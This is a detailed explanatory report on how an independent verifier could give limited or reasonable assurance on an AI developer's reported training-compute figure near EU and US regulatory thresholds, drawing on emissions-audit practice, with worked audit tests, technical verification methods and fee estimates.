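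Suppose a company uses 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example. That is more than 3.0 × 10^24, a third of the reported 9 × 10^24, so the company would conclude that it has become the provider (the AI Act's term for the responsible developer) of an ordinary general-purpose model. But it is less than 3.4 × 10^24, a third of the correct total, so the company is not a provider.

If the company modifying a model doesn't know the original compute figure and can't estimate it, its limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original developer mistakenly classifies a model with systemic risk as one without it, the modifying company's limit is a hundred times lower than it should be.

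The rule also appears to leave a gap. Suppose the original developer had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company added 2 × 10^24. Training the modified model would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The second company would not normally become the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company is not responsible for the modification. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative and could decide such a case differently, or designate the model because of its capabilities.

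### Who can check the figure in the EU?

The Commission may never see a figure below the threshold, because the duty to notify applies only above it. Developers must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the contents of this documentation. But developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer of an open-source model that wrongly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore believe it need not document the calculation.

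The Commission can still request information under powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers also let it evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent out requests for information in late August and is reviewing answers from more than 30 companies. These requests concern safety and security measures, and receiving one doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

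The Commission's evaluations could also cover the records behind a compute figure. The Commission has consulted on draft rules that would let it obtain access to source code, model weights and infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The draft also sets independence criteria for outside experts, who would work for the Commission. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* adds that the draft covers how the Commission selects these experts and the procedural safeguards for developers that face a fine. The AI Act doesn't require a developer to have its compute figure independently verified, and it doesn't mention reasonable or limited assurance.

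The Commission is unlikely to recalculate many compute figures itself. When its powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), who also have to evaluate capabilities and safety measures.

The Commission can fine a developer for failing to notify it or for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If the developer in the example has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The developer would also have been subject to the duties for models with systemic risk since the day its model crossed the threshold, so it may have missed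 several of them by the time anyone finds the error.

### Audits in the United States

SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. Developers must state in their transparency reports how far they involved outside evaluators, but these evaluators assess a model's risks. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which wouldn't obviously cover a wrong compute figure. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure, incident reports and a new state office.

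Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists annual independent audits for large frontier developers, with rules on auditor access, record retention and publication of results. The audits are due to begin in 2028. The summary doesn't mention an assurance level or the compute figure, so a developer should agree on both with the auditor before signing a contract for its first audit.

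Only developers above the threshold have to hire an auditor under such a law, so even thorough audits could miss the most important error, a figure that wrongly puts a developer below the threshold. If a company's only large model is reported at 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the correct figure is 1.02 × 10^26, the company would have no audit that could catch the mistake. If the company has another model that is clearly above the threshold, it has to hire an auditor anyway, who could also check the borderline model if the contract includes it.

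California legislators also introduced AB 1405 in 2025, a bill that provides for a public register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. The register would help clients find a verifier and complain about a bad one, but it wouldn't require developers to commission an audit. Clients in California should check the bill's current status before they choose a firm.

### "Reasonable assurance" in SB 1047

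The phrase "reasonable assurance" appears in drafts of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. Those drafts would have required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August 2024, legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care", and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

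"Reasonable assurance" in SB 1047 was a standard for the developer's own conduct, not a verifier's conclusion on a reported statement. A developer could have met that duty without any outsider checking its compute figure, and a verifier can give reasonable assurance on a model's compute figure even if the model is dangerous. Anyone who finds the phrase in an AI policy or contract should check who is giving the assurance and what it covers.

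## Testing a compute figure at each level

The developer in the example reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and concludes that its model is below the EU threshold of 10^25. It has left out 0.4 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 0.8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Suppose it hires a verifier who doesn't know about either omission.

A search found no assurance standard written for training compute. The closest material is general. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from an AI audit firm, describes ISAE 3000 as a good base that needs more work to be sufficient. The Cloud Security Alliance has guidelines for auditing the controls in developers' training environments. AI auditing as a whole is also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and over 66% of the audits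 were concepts or proposals. A verifier would therefore have to work under ISAE 3000 and design its own tests, and the emissions rules are a sensible model.

### Agreeing on the claim

The verifier and the developer first write down exactly what the developer claims. "Our model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP" is too vague. The statement should name the model version, the cutoff date for the training counted, and the counting rules, which here are the European Commission's. The version matters because developers often make many post-trained models from one pre-trained model, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* points out, and each may have had a different amount of further training. The statement should also specify whether the verifier will give a conclusion on the number, on the claim that it is below the threshold, or on both.

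An understatement of more than 1.0 × 10^24, or 11% of the reported figure, would put the model above the threshold, so materiality can't be higher than that. The verifier might plan its tests around 0.7 × 10^24 to allow for errors it doesn't find.

Before signing, the verifier checks that the evidence exists. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of cluster specifications for each training phase, utilisation rates, training duration, model architecture, and the estimation method with its assumptions. For a reasonable-assurance engagement, the verifier also needs job records from every cluster the developer used and permission to contact its cloud providers.

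### The limited-assurance programme

The verifier first redoes the calculation, multiplying 6 by the 100 billion parameters in the model's configuration file and the 15 trillion tokens in the training log to get 9 × 10^24. The verifier could catch a misplaced zero or a parameter count from the wrong model this way, but finds no error here because the developer calculated pre-training correctly.

Next, the verifier asks how the developer decided what to include in the figure. If the verifier asks only whether it includes all training, the manager may honestly say yes, thinking of pre-training. It is better to go through the Commission's list and ask about each activity by name. Most people who worked on the model will know that it had reinforcement learning, but fewer will know that an older model generated some of the training data, because a different team did that work months earlier.

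An honest omission is therefore easier to find by asking than the faulty gas meter was. Suppose the questions have a 70% chance of revealing the reinforcement learning and a 30% chance of revealing the synthetic data (both percentages are invented). If the two are independent, the verifier has a 21% chance of finding both. It needs both because the total stays below the threshold if it adds only the reinforcement learning (9.8 × 10^24) or only the synthetic data (9.4 × 10^24). A verifier that finds one omission should suspect others and keep looking, which would improve the odds.

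The verifier then compares the architecture-based estimate with a hardware-based one. Suppose the developer trained the model on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.16 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 33 days to reach 9 × 10^24 operations. The developer's schedule shows a run of 33 days, so the two estimates agree.

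This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually measure utilisation by counting the tokens the chips process per second, calculating the operations this requires from the size of the model, and dividing by the chips' peak. If the 40% was measured this way, it already contains the architecture-based estimate, and multiplying it by the chips' peak and running time gives back the same 9 × 10^24 operations, much as the first two tests at the factory compared the gas meter with itself. The comparison still checks the running time and the number of chips, but an independent estimate would need utilisation data from another source, such as the chips' own activity counters. Even then, both estimates would cover only pre-training, so they could agree while omitting the same 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

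An assurer can also check the compute figure against energy use. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling (an assumed value), the run needed about 8.8 gigawatt-hours. The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. A documented figure of 9 gigawatt-hours would be consistent with the compute figure. But the developer may have estimated this energy from the same chip-hours, and the electricity used for reinforcement learning may be on another site's bill.

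Finally, the verifier checks the cloud invoices. The pre-training run took 6.3 million chip-hours, and if the developer supplies only the invoices for that cluster, they match that figure. If the verifier asks for every invoice from the start of data preparation to the model's release, it might find 10.8 million chip-hours and ask about the other 4.5 million. Suppose the manager says these were used for research and evaluations, which the Commission's rules exclude, and that this is only partly true. Under the limited assurance requirements in ISAE 3410, the verifier would have to consider whether to do more, but it wouldn't automatically have to obtain evidence for the manager's answer. A careful verifier would ask for a breakdown, because 4.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation could account for 6.4 × 10^24 operations, more than six times the gap between the reported figure and the threshold.

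### The reasonable-assurance programme

A verifier giving reasonable assurance does all of this and then gathers evidence for the answers. It also assesses the risks separately for each assertion. For a figure just below a threshold, the main risks are that the developer has left out a run or wrongly labelled work as excluded under the rules.

The verifier begins with the controls over job records. A scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, normally records each job's owner, start and end times and number of chips. The verifier checks who can edit or delete these records, whether staff can run a job without labelling it with a project name, and whether anyone reviews the labels. It can also watch an engineer try to start an unlabelled job, and test a random sample of labels. As with the fuel records in the EU ETS example, if 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 41 jobs would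 have about a 12% chance of including none of them.

Digital signatures can make such records more reliable by helping the verifier detect later changes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records that link a run's start and end times, its chip type and a checksum of its logs to the exact model file the run produced. The checksum is a short code that changes if someone alters the logs. A signature can't show that the original entry was correct or that every run has a record.

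The verifier next asks the cloud provider to confirm how many chips of each type the developer used, in which periods and under which accounts. The provider should reply directly to the verifier. The request should also cover subsidiaries and resellers, since a bill in another company's name wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts. For chips the developer owns, the verifier can check purchase records and electricity bills and count the machines on site.

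With a confirmed total of 10.8 million chip-hours, the verifier can reconcile all cluster time to named jobs. The table below shows what the result might look like in the example. The calculation assumes 40% utilisation for training and 10% for generating text, because chips doing the latter often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The last five rows are invented.

| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | In the reported figure? | Should it count? |
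|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.1 | No | Yes |
| Exploratory research | 1.0 | No | No |
| Evaluations | 0.3 | No | No |
| Idle time and repairs | 0.9 | No | No |
| Jobs without a label | 0.2 | No | Unknown |
| Total | 10.8 | | |

The two omissions are easier to see in chip-hours than in operations, because they add a third to the chip-hours but only 13% to the reported operations. Generating text uses the chips inefficiently, so a verifier that applied 40% utilisation to all the extra time would overestimate the missing compute at about 3 × 10^24 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^24. Once the verifier has identified the jobs, it can calculate their compute more accurately from the tokens they processed.

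The verifier then tests the excluded categories, because a developer that wants to report a low figure has a reason to put training jobs there. It can start with the largest "research" jobs and check whether a later job loaded the parameters they saved. If so, the earlier job contributed to the model and wasn't just research. Chips listed as idle should show low power use. Chips that several jobs share are harder to check because, as Erben and colleagues note, current tools can't measure utilisation separately for each process.

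The verifier also samples logs and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Suppose each training step processes 16 million tokens. The full run then takes 937,500 steps, and 1,000 steps take about 51 minutes. The verifier can pick a few pairs of checkpoints, confirm that the model has 100 billion parameters, and compare the recorded times and token counts with these figures. If 1,000 steps took 80 minutes, the cause might be a hardware failure or other work on the same chips. At the rate Erben and colleagues give for very large clusters, 8,000 chips would have a failure about every six hours, or more than 120 in the whole run. They also cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3, so a developer that attributes much of the extra time to failures should be able to show the repair records.

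If the earliest checkpoint contains random numbers, the developer trained the model from scratch. If it contains the parameters of an existing model, the compute used to train that model counts too, even if another company supplied the chips.

Finally, the verifier traces the released model back to its origins. It finds that the released parameters differ from those at the end of pre-training, so some later process must have changed them. It follows the chain of checkpoints backwards to the reinforcement learning jobs, whose logs show the 1 trillion tokens the model generated and then trained on. The verifier also traces the training data back to its sources. The data includes 200 billion tokens of in-house synthetic text, but the job that produced them generated 2 trillion tokens, and the Commission's rules count them all. If the developer had instead bought synthetic data from another company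 or generated it through another company's service, its own clusters would have no record of it, so the verifier would also check the purchase invoices.

### At which step each omission appears

| Test | Level | Reinforcement learning (0.8 × 10^24) | Synthetic data (0.4 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the figure | Both | Missed | Missed |
| Ask about each activity on the Commission's list | Both | Probably found if the developer is honest | Found if the right person answers |
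| Compare the two estimates for pre-training | Both | Missed | Missed |
| Compare with the energy used for pre-training | Both | Missed | Missed |
| Compare with all cloud bills | Both | Unexplained chip-hours | Unexplained chip-hours |
| Test controls over job records | Reasonable | May reveal wrong or missing labels | May reveal wrong or missing labels |
| Confirm usage with the cloud provider | Reasonable | Confirms the total to explain | Confirms the total to explain |
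| Reconcile cluster time to named jobs | Reasonable | Found | Found |
| Sample pre-training logs and checkpoints | Reasonable | Missed | Missed |
| Trace the released model and its data | Reasonable | Found | Found |

The reasonable-assurance programme has two different ways of finding each omission, so one bad record needn't hide it, whereas the limited-assurance programme depends mostly on one conversation going well. For example, if someone has labelled the reinforcement learning as research, the reconciliation may miss it, but the released parameters will still differ from those at the end of pre-training.

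### Why completeness is the hard part

Completeness matters much less when a developer says its model is above the threshold than when it says the model is below, because a single unreported run can make a below-threshold claim wrong. If the developer claims 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has solid support for the above-threshold classification once it has evidence for a little more than 10^25, and any omitted run would only raise the total.

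A verifier can't find an omitted training run by sampling from the developer's list, however carefully it checks the runs on that list. It has to start from things that exist whether or not the developer reported them, such as chips, bills and the released model, and work towards the compute figure. An EU ETS verifier does the same when it walks around a site looking for boilers missing from the monitoring plan.

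The reported figure is 1.0 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. H100 chips running at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in 0.7 million chip-hours. At 60%, the top of the usual range, they take 0.47 million, or only about 0.23 million if they also use an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed. The verifier can therefore leave only 2% to 6.5% of the 10.8 million chip-hours unexplained, depending on which of these speeds it assumes.

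The task is much easier for a developer with little computing capacity. If the developer had access to only 4 million H100-hours and used them all for 16-bit training at 60% utilisation, it would reach 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier wouldn't need to classify any jobs, but would still have to confirm that the developer had no access to other chips, hadn't started from someone else's model and hadn't used data generated elsewhere.

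Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more pessimistic about finding undisclosed training runs. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At levels 1 and 2, auditors can't detect undisclosed runs and will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, even though at level 2 they receive records of how the company allocates its compute. Level 3 audits could detect major undisclosed runs, given adequate compute accounting. They expect level 3 to be ready in early 2027 at best.

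These levels don't correspond to those in ISAE 3000, although the paper calls level 1 "limited assurance". The paper's levels describe audits of a company's safety and security practices, while verifiers of a compute claim can put all their effort into one number. Reasonable assurance therefore seems achievable for a developer that rents its chips from independent providers and keeps good job records. It is much harder to justify if the developer owns its data centres and the verifier has reason to suspect deliberate concealment.

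### The Joint Research Centre's options

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues examine several ways a regulator could check a reported compute figure or find an unreported training run.

| Option | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hardware-based and architecture-based estimates | Very large errors | The developer supplies the inputs to both |
| Estimate chip use from energy consumption | A rough check by another method | The energy data must be detailed enough |
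| Obtain usage data from cloud providers | An upper limit on the size of a training run | Developers can use several providers or belong to the same group as one |
| Make cloud providers identify large customers | Who had enough compute for a large run | Most data centres are outside Europe |
| Map large clusters | Who owns enough chips | It may require intrusive monitoring |
| Infer compute from a model's performance | Whether a figure far below the threshold is plausible | The relationship is only approximate |
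| Protect whistleblowers | Concealment that documents don't reveal | Someone has to come forward |
| Monitor activity on the chips themselves | Both false figures and hidden runs | The technology isn't available yet |

The study considers comparing the two estimates highly feasible, because the Commission can already request the necessary documents. But the estimates can differ by up to a factor of two without any fraud. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough information, they differed by a factor of about 1.4. The study would treat estimates as implausible if they differed by more than a factor of ten, a threshold far too high to detect an omission of 13%.

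The study also suggests using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that gives more weight to the smaller one. If the architecture-based estimate were 9 × 10^24 and the hardware-based one were 1.4 times as high, at 1.26 × 10^25, the harmonic mean would be 1.05 × 10^25. So an ordinary difference between the methods could move the model across the threshold. The Commission didn't adopt this suggestion in its guidelines.

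According to the study, comparing a developer's own documents can't expose fraud, because a developer that falsifies one estimate can adjust the other to match. To verify the figure directly, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. An independent verifier could be that third party, which is probably the best argument for an assurance engagement on a compute figure.

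One advantage of cloud data is that they come from outside the developer. Providers already collect much of what a regulator would need, but around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it difficult for the EU to demand the data. The study therefore suggests that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance. A verifier can get the same data by writing permission to contact the provider into the contract.

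### Which technical methods are ready?

Researchers are working on methods that would make a verifier less dependent on the developer's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms. Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are ready for use now. Software that recognises training from patterns of chip activity is also ready, but only when the operator cooperates. On-chip meters, proofs of training and secure enclaves for large training runs still need research and development.

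Replaying parts of a training run is the closest of these to ordinary audit work. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data order, and the verifier repeats selected intervals to see whether it gets the same result. Under the protocol in *OVIG* (2026), the developer must publish cryptographic fingerprints of its checkpoints before it learns which intervals the checkers will repeat, so it can't swap the checkpoints. A verifier could follow the same order today by collecting the fingerprints before it announces its sample. A full replay is harder, because repeating a single 51-minute interval from the example would occupy 8,000 chips, and the results may differ slightly even when nobody has cheated. Replay also tests only the intervals the developer has saved, so it provides little evidence about completeness.

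A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't easily inspect or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses one to recheck blocks of a fine-tuning run, accepting small numerical differences. Ansari reported in April 2026 that enclaves on current AI chips didn't yet support work spread across several chips, and the run in the example used 8,000.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove cryptographically that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing the model or the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 33-day run, proving it would take the same chips about 90 years. A finished proof is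 quick to check, but it covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove, so it can't show that the developer did no other training.

On-chip meters would address completeness more directly by counting operations as they happen. H100 chips already have activity counters, but these are designed for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

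Power measurements don't rely on the developer's software, but they set only a weak limit on hidden computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that even a perfect power reading could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, it was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test with a deliberately disguised workload, they could hide at least 41%. With further restrictions, including a verifier who can rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

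It may be easier to recognise what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns the pattern of permitted work from the electric current a chip draws. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it could fail without warning if the operator trained a model while the verifier was recording the permitted work. The experiment used one H200 chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so the method is still at the laboratory stage.

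Complete systems that combine several methods are at an even earlier stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes one that rival states could add to existing data centres, but presents it as a working draft and asks experts to point out its errors. For an engagement starting now, the practical tools are cloud confirmations, job records, site inspections and checkpoint comparisons.

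### How the evidence compares with emissions

| Evidence | Factory in the EU ETS | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement | A gas meter with a limit on its uncertainty | Logs from systems the developer controls |
| Method | A monitoring plan that the authority has approved | A method the developer has chosen |
| Outside record | The fuel supplier's invoices | The cloud provider's usage records, if the developer rents its chips |
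| From the record to the result | The fuel's carbon content largely determines its CO2 | Operations per chip-hour depend on utilisation and number format |
| Boundary | A physical site | Jobs on any cluster in any country |
| Repeating the process | Impossible once the gas has burned | Possible for saved parts of a run |

The approved monitoring plan probably makes the biggest difference. A compute verifier has no such plan, so it must first judge whether the developer's method and boundary fit the guidelines, and whether the developer's choices are reasonable where the guidelines don't settle a point, such as how to treat abandoned training. A developer could reduce this problem by writing its own monitoring plan before training starts and giving the verifier a dated copy. No authority would have approved the plan, but the developer couldn't change its rules later to get a figure below the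 threshold.

Outside records are also less informative for compute than for emissions. If a factory burns 10% more gas than it reports, the invoice from a supplier with its own meter will show the difference. A cloud bill reflects how long the chips were available, so it stays the same if they do 10% more work per hour than the developer reports. Cloud records are therefore only weak evidence of how many operations the chips performed, though they are strong evidence of chip time, and the verifier has to get the rest from the developer's logs.

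Compute is easier to verify than emissions in one respect, because training leaves detailed traces. A verifier can't examine the gas emitted last March, but it can open a checkpoint saved then and count its parameters, if the developer kept the file. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so the verifier and developer should agree before training starts on which ones to keep.

### When the verifier must qualify or refuse an opinion

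If the developer corrects its figure to 1.02 × 10^25 and withdraws the claim to be below the threshold, the verifier can give a clean opinion on the new number. If the developer refuses, the verifier should give an adverse opinion, because the error is larger than materiality and the claim about the threshold is false.

Missing evidence requires more judgement. Suppose the developer had left nothing out, the correct count of all known work was 9.0 × 10^24, and only the 0.2 million unlabelled chip-hours remained unexplained. Even at 60% utilisation in 16-bit format, they could add only 0.43 × 10^24. The total would stay below 9.5 × 10^24, so the verifier could still give a clean opinion. If 1.5 million chip-hours were unexplained, they could add 3.2 × 10^24, and the verifier couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

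In that case, a qualified opinion on the number might still be useful. The verifier could state that the figure complies with the criteria except for the possible effect of 1.5 million chip-hours for which the developer has no records. A similar exception to the claim about the threshold would remove what users most want to know, so the verifier should give no opinion on that claim.

If the developer won't let the verifier contact its cloud provider or see the job records for one cluster, the verifier must look for other evidence of equal quality. If there is none and the gap could hide a material amount of training, the verifier can't give a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The verifier should at least state in the report what the developer refused, so that a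 regulator can ask for it.

The verifier should turn down the work at the start if the developer has already deleted its job records, or if it insists that the engagement cover only pre-training while advertising the result as proof that the model is below the threshold. In either case, no amount of testing would support the claim, even at limited assurance. The verifier could still accept an engagement on pre-training compute alone if the developer agreed to describe it that way and to publish the exclusion next to the figure.

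## What each level costs

A company that commissions assurance pays the verifier's fee and the cost of the staff and systems that produce records the verifier can test. Published figures often combine the two, and some include work unrelated to emissions. The SEC estimated the verifier's fee separately for limited and reasonable assurance, but it did so for a climate disclosure rule that has never taken effect.

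The SEC proposed this rule in 2022 and adopted a narrower version in March 2024. It suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in March 2025. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw the rule. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that on 31 August the SEC was still reviewing more than 19,000 comments on that proposal. The SEC's figures are therefore forecasts, and no company has paid for assurance under the rule.

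### What the SEC expected verifiers to charge

Only the original proposal, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (SEC, 2022), gives fees for both levels. The SEC started with the financial audit fees that listed companies paid in fiscal year 2020. The median was about $2.8 million for "large accelerated filers", broadly companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, and about $990,000 for "accelerated filers", the next group down. An academic study suggested that assurance on a sustainability report costs 5% to 10% of the audit fee. The SEC applied these percentages and then adjusted the results because emissions are only part of a sustainability report, verifiers might charge more for work that goes into an SEC filing, and the two levels have different prices.

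| Company | Level | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated filer | Limited | $30,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Accelerated filer | Reasonable | $50,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Large accelerated filer | Limited | $75,000 | $110,000 | $145,000 |
| Large accelerated filer | Reasonable | $115,000 | $175,000 | $235,000 |

At the median, one year of reasonable assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions costs 1.67 times as much as limited assurance for the smaller companies and 1.59 times as much for the larger ones.

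The ratio of about 1.6 is weaker evidence than it looks in the table because it is partly an assumption. The SEC put an average price difference into the calculation instead of comparing two quotes for the same company.

It is at least plausible. In the earlier sampling example, the verifier needed about three times as many records for reasonable assurance as for limited assurance (41 instead of 14). But verifiers do some work in full at both levels, such as agreeing the terms, reconciling the report with the records and writing the conclusion. If this common work takes up 70% of a limited engagement and the remaining 30% triples, a reasonable engagement takes 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 times as much work. If the common work takes up half, the ratio is 2.

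The SEC's later estimate for limited assurance is $56,916 a year per affected company, which it calculated in a 2026 document by adjusting its 2024 estimates for inflation. Even with that adjustment, the figure is roughly 40% lower than the average of about $98,000 that the 2022 medians would give for the 2,348 large accelerated filers and 541 accelerated filers the SEC counted in 2025. The SEC based the 2024 estimates partly on comments from companies and others, whose own estimates varied widely. A budget based on either figure should allow for a large error.

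Fees could also change once a law makes assurance compulsory. In 2022 the SEC expected that fees might fall as verifiers gained experience and competed for clients. Some commenters warned that they could rise instead, at least in the short term, because there were too few verifiers to meet a sudden increase in demand. That warning applies even more to training compute, because verifiers would have to learn to test it from scratch.

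### The company's own costs

According to the 2024 estimates, a company would spend $151,000 in the first year on measuring and disclosing its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and $67,000 in each later year. This cost falls once the company's systems are in place, but the SEC treats the verifier's fee as an annual cost.

Reporting costs would also have started before assurance costs. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Climate Change Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* (2024) gives 2026 as the first year of emissions reporting for the largest companies and 2029 as the first year of limited assurance. Such a company would have spent $285,000 on three years of reporting before it hired a verifier.

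Morrison Foerster quotes much larger SEC estimates for the first year, at just over $1.0 million for accelerated and large accelerated filers and $862,000 for everyone else. These totals cover the whole rule, including disclosures about climate risks and notes to the financial statements. Limited assurance is the cheapest annual item the SEC lists. The notes to the financial statements are the most expensive, at $395,138, or about seven times as much.

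Some cost figures for auditors don't include assurance. The SEC's 2022 document describes a large manufacturer that had no third-party assurance on its climate disclosures but spent $400,000 a year on auditors and consultants for its climate reporting, plus $200,000 to $350,000 on its own staff. A British government estimate in the same document includes $30,300 a year for internal audit, which a company's own employees can do and which doesn't replace an independent verifier.

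Staff time may cost more than the verifier. A commenter told the SEC about seven large companies whose employees spent 7,500 to 10,000 hours a year on climate reporting. At an assumed $400 an hour, the SEC's median fee for reasonable assurance at a large company would buy about 440 hours of the verifier's time. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the employees' hours cover more than emissions. Still, a budget with only the verifier's fee is incomplete.

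Good records reduce these costs. One provider of carbon accounting software estimated that a company with no data or procedures would spend $45,000 in its first year calculating Scope 1 and 2 emissions, compared with $25,000 for a company that already had both. Adding Scope 3 would cost the first company another $80,000 and the second another $25,000. These figures exclude the cost of assurance.

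### California and the EU ETS

California's SB 253 could eventually produce real prices for limited assurance, but that will take time. According to Mondaq, the state was aiming for a first reporting deadline of 10 November 2026, three months later than originally planned, and limited assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions was still only a staff proposal at the end of August. The state also plans to charge reporting companies a fee, which they would need to budget for separately from the verifier's.

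An operator in the EU ETS can't choose a cheaper level of assurance. The SEC's fee figures are also a poor guide to what the operator would pay, because they are for a whole listed company, while an EU ETS verification covers one site with an approved monitoring plan.

Suppose that verifying the factory from the earlier example takes 80 hours at €150 an hour (both numbers are invented). The fee is €12,000, or 0.08% of the €15.55 million that the factory's allowances cost. A site that emits only 5,000 tonnes might need half the time. Its €6,000 fee would be about 1.5% of the cost of its allowances, or €1.20 per tonne, compared with 6 cents per tonne for the factory.

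### An estimate for a compute claim

Assurance of compute claims has no established market price, so a cost estimate has to start from the hours of work. The table below illustrates this for the developer in the running example, which reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and rents its chips. All the hours are assumptions.

| Work | Limited | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the claim, the counting rules and the terms | 40 | 60 |
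| Understand the records and assess the risks | 40 | 100 |
| Recalculate, ask questions, compare with energy use and bills | 100 | 120 |
| Test controls over job records | 0 | 120 |
| Obtain confirmations from cloud providers | 0 | 60 |
| Reconcile chip time to jobs and test the excluded ones | 0 | 280 |
| Check logs and checkpoints, trace the model and its data | 0 | 160 |
| Review the work and write the report | 70 | 100 |
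| Total hours | 250 | 1,000 |
| Fee at $400 an hour | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The SEC's figures support the total hours for limited assurance better than the total for reasonable assurance. Its median fee for limited assurance at a large company, $110,000, would buy 275 hours at the same rate of $400 an hour. Its highest fee for reasonable assurance, $235,000, would buy fewer than 600.

If the SEC's ratio of 1.6 held for compute, reasonable assurance would cost $160,000, or 400 hours. This seems too little, because the four kinds of work that appear at both levels already take 380 hours in the reasonable engagement, which would leave only 20 for the work that limited assurance doesn't include. In a carbon engagement, the verifier has to learn about many sites and sources at either level. The limited programme for a single compute figure is short, and most of the extra hours at the higher level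 go into looking for training that the developer didn't report. A ratio of four is therefore defensible for a first engagement, but a client quoted $200,000 should ask how many hours the verifier has allowed for the reconciliation rather than dismiss the quote.

If many jobs in the developer's records have no labels and the reconciliation takes twice as long, the total rises to 1,280 hours, or $512,000. If the developer has too few chips to have reached the threshold even by training on them continuously, the verifier can skip the reconciliation, and the fee falls to $288,000.

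A second engagement, covering a new model, should also be cheaper. Suppose the verifier needs half as long for the first two rows and for the tests of controls because it already knows the systems. This saves 140 hours and reduces the fee to $344,000. The saving disappears if the developer has moved to a different cluster or changed its job scheduler since the first engagement.

A client comparing quotes should ask for the hours in each category, the rate, and the price of a repeat engagement. The contract should also let the verifier charge for extra time when it finds a problem, as the EU ETS regulation requires.

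### What the developer spends itself

The developer has to find documents, answer questions and write software to extract job records. If two engineers spend six weeks on this for reasonable assurance, at an internal cost of $200 an hour, that adds $96,000. If the developer doesn't yet label its jobs reliably, building a system to do so might take another 500 hours, a one-time cost of $100,000. Limited assurance might need only 120 hours of staff time, which would add $24,000.

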